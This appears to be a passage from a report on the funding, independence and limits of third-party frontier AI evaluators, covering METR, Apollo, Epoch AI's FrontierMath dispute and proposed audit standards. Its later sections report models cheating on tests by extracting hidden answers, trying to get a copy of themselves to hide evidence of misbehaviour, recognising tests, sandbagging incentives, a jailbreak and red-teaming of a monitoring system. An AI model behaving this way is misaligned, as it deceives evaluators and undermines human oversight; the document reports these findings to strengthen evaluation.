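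The institute also belongs to a government with other interests. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their AI in public services. Ministers who want those projects to succeed might not welcome a damning report, though they would also be embarrassed if a model their own institute had tested caused a disaster.

Because the institute helps fund METR, neither would be ideal for rechecking the other's work. The field is so small that any two experienced evaluators may have a similar link.

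### Free computing, shares and changes of job

METR does not take developers' money, but it uses their models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens". This access is valuable because running a capable agent for hours on hundreds of tasks is expensive. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* lists it among METR's conflicting incentives, and notes that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. In the earlier model of Corvid's incentives, the free computing would be part of *F*, the future profit that an evaluator could lose by being harsh. A developer could reduce the problem by promising a fixed amount of computing several years ahead, whatever the evaluator published.

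At the time of that post, METR's founder, Barnes, was also open to donations from employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. This policy doesn't cover former employees, who may own a lot of shares in those companies.

Many evaluators used to work for the companies they now assess. Barnes worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and its team on readiness for advanced AI, and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Dean Ball moved the other way, from Fathom to OpenAI.

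Former developer employees know where to look for problems, and some left because they were unhappy with what they saw. An evaluator's hope of a future job at a developer may be a bigger worry than a past job at one. Barnes says "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it hard for METR to recruit. An ambitious tester at METR or Apollo knows that the companies reading their reports could offer several times their salary. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These periods would probably have to be short, because good testers might otherwise skip evaluation and go straight to a developer.

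### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept the problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

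On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that only a verbal agreement kept it from training models on them. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, admitted that the group should have been more open. Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu regretted not negotiating harder.

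Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. That version was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. But Epoch AI could have answered the suspicion much more easily if OpenAI had never had the solutions, or if a large secret set of problems had been ready from the start.

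A developer's payment for a test can therefore cause problems even if the evaluator marks every answer honestly. Secrecy caused much of the harm here, because the mathematicians could have refused to take part if Epoch AI had told them about the funding. Philanthropists have since paid for more of its work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $70,000 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026.

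### Rules that evaluators have proposed for themselves

In late 2025, a group of evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum and released its first standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the launch invitation, describes the forum as a network of leading independent organisations working in the public interest. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. Its rule on disclosing financial dependence would have covered a deal like the one between OpenAI and Epoch AI.

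A common standard also gives an evaluator some bargaining power. METR or Apollo can tell a developer's lawyers that no member of the forum accepts a certain clause, which is easier than objecting alone. This works only if the developer can't get a respectable report from someone outside the forum.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI published in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit could have missed. Its many co-authors include Ball, Gabriel Weil, and staff of METR, Apollo, Fathom and the product tester UL Solutions, though not all of them endorse every claim. Some of their employers would gain if audits became normal.

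| Level | Length and rough cost | Independence | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, income from several sources, disclosed terms | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Someone other than the developer pays | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
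| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It lists METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1, so some of the best work in the field has only just reached the lowest level. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

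It seems a mistake to wait for level 3 before taking control of payment away from the developer. Level 3 needs new technology for monitoring training runs, but an independent fund needs only a bank account and someone to choose the auditors. Gujarat set up such a fund for pollution auditors in 2009. METR already meets the payment condition, although its access falls well short of level 3. At the paper's prices, its $71 million would pay for at least 118 level 1 audits if it spent nothing on research. Few other evaluators could raise that much. Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it would be a poor choice to decide which evaluators get the money.

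The call for evaluators to have several sources of income is sensible but hard to meet. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed audit client for two years in a row. An AI evaluator that earned all its income equally from frontier developers would need seven of them as clients to stay below 15%, and there are perhaps ten in the world. In practice it would also need other work, such as testing simpler systems for hospitals or banks.

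*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a middle position on liability. It would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, and it warns against a "liability gap" in which nobody is held responsible for harm. Auditors who leaked confidential information would be liable under their contracts, and a body modelled on the PCAOB could revoke an auditor's accreditation for bad work. This proposal is much better for victims than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, but few best practices are established yet, so a court would have little to compare an auditor's work with.

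These proposals come largely from people who do the testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, writing from the public's perspective, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It says useful assessment has to cover the most important causes of risk and the harms that affect people most. The frontier evaluators concentrate on catastrophes, which is reasonable given their small staffs, but no amount of work on rogue agents would help the bookshop's owner judge whether a particular product can be trusted with a boiler.

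California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, but lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a story by the news site CalMatters.

### Europe's code of practice

Europe has stronger evaluation requirements than the United States, at least on paper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Developers that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, as well as doing their own tests. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code suggests 20 working days is enough for most risks. Developers also may not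 store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is necessary while the field is so small, but it slightly rewards a developer for being strict about which evaluators it lets in.

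The code lets the developer choose its evaluator, and "adequate" and "independent" can be read in many ways. In June 2026, ten months after the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply, the European Commission was still asking experts what independence and qualifications evaluators should have (*Call for participants*, 2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that general risk management standards don't help much, because they mention independent review without explaining how to secure it.

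*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between developer and evaluator cover access, security, independence and legal protection. Developers have a fair reason to stop evaluators from taking copies home, since a leak could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But the paper warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the assessment. It suggests, among other things, that a third party hold the notes in escrow, so that an inspector or a court could later see them without the developer having had a chance to edit them.

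### What evaluators learn from the inside

Evaluators would have learned much less without developers' cooperation, which is a good answer to critics who say the two are too close. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is probably the best example. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model with fewer restrictions, and information about incidents inside the company.

METR then published several findings unflattering to OpenAI. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI's incident reports included cases of the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An outsider might have caught the cheating after release but would not have known about the incidents.

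Other invited evaluators have also published bad news. The pilot report on four companies concluded that their internal agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way to make GPT-5.5 answer every harmful cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

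These findings show that access is valuable, but they are weaker support for letting developers pay evaluators, because most of them came from METR and the British institute, which developers don't pay. Apollo's work on GPT-5.5, described below, is a better example of a paid evaluator reporting something awkward for the developer. The published record also can't show what developers persuaded evaluators to leave out. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading.

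### Why a sound report may be weak evidence for the developer

Even if Corvid did honest, competent work and Halden published all of it, the report might help Halden less in court than its lawyers hoped, because a test result applies only to the model and set-up tested, on the day of the test.

#### The model changes

Developers often update their systems without inviting the evaluator back. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for when the underlying model stays the same but the system behaves differently because the developer has given it a new tool or relaxed a filter. If Halden added control of heating systems a month after Corvid's tests, the bookshop owner's lawyer could easily challenge those tests by asking which version Corvid had tested.

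A developer also runs many systems at once, which may include an experimental version that only its staff can use or one with fewer restrictions for a particular customer. An evaluator can be right about the main product and know nothing about the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit reports state the conditions under which they remain valid and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Developers might dislike this because an expired report looks worse than one that is merely old.

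#### The result depends on the set-up

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended heavily on how METR treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
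| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well have been right, but a hostile lawyer could say that METR's own measurement had failed and that it had relied on OpenAI's figures instead.

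Test results also depend on how much computing the evaluator can use. When the British institute let models use ten times as many tokens in a simulated cyberattack, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that gives an evaluator too little computing can therefore get a reassuring result even if everyone is honest. OpenAI now recommends that reports describe such results as a lower limit on what a model can do. It also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to include at least one run with its own software, Codex. This probably makes the tests more accurate, but it also gives OpenAI more say in how outsiders test its models.

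#### The model may recognise the test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model might also detect tests and behave better during them, even if nobody designed it to.

Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. A model could avoid this by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everything correctly. But in 52% of these cases, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the versions without the threat.

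Similarly, METR found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Both findings make good behaviour in a test less informative, but they don't prove that the results were wrong, because a model can reason this way and still behave as it would elsewhere.

Halden's agent makes an irreversible mistake in 1.5% of tasks, so Corvid should expect to see six in 400. In the worst case, the agent might identify 95% of the tasks as likely tests and make no mistakes in them. Only the other 20 tasks could then reveal a mistake, and there would be a 74% chance that Corvid saw none and honestly reported a result that was almost worthless.

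Evaluators can partly correct for this if they can read the model's reasoning and exclude the cases in which it suspected a test. Only the developer can give them that access, and the method fails if the model learns to hide its suspicions. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because a company that could detect it would probably also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had become better at avoiding detection. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's systems.
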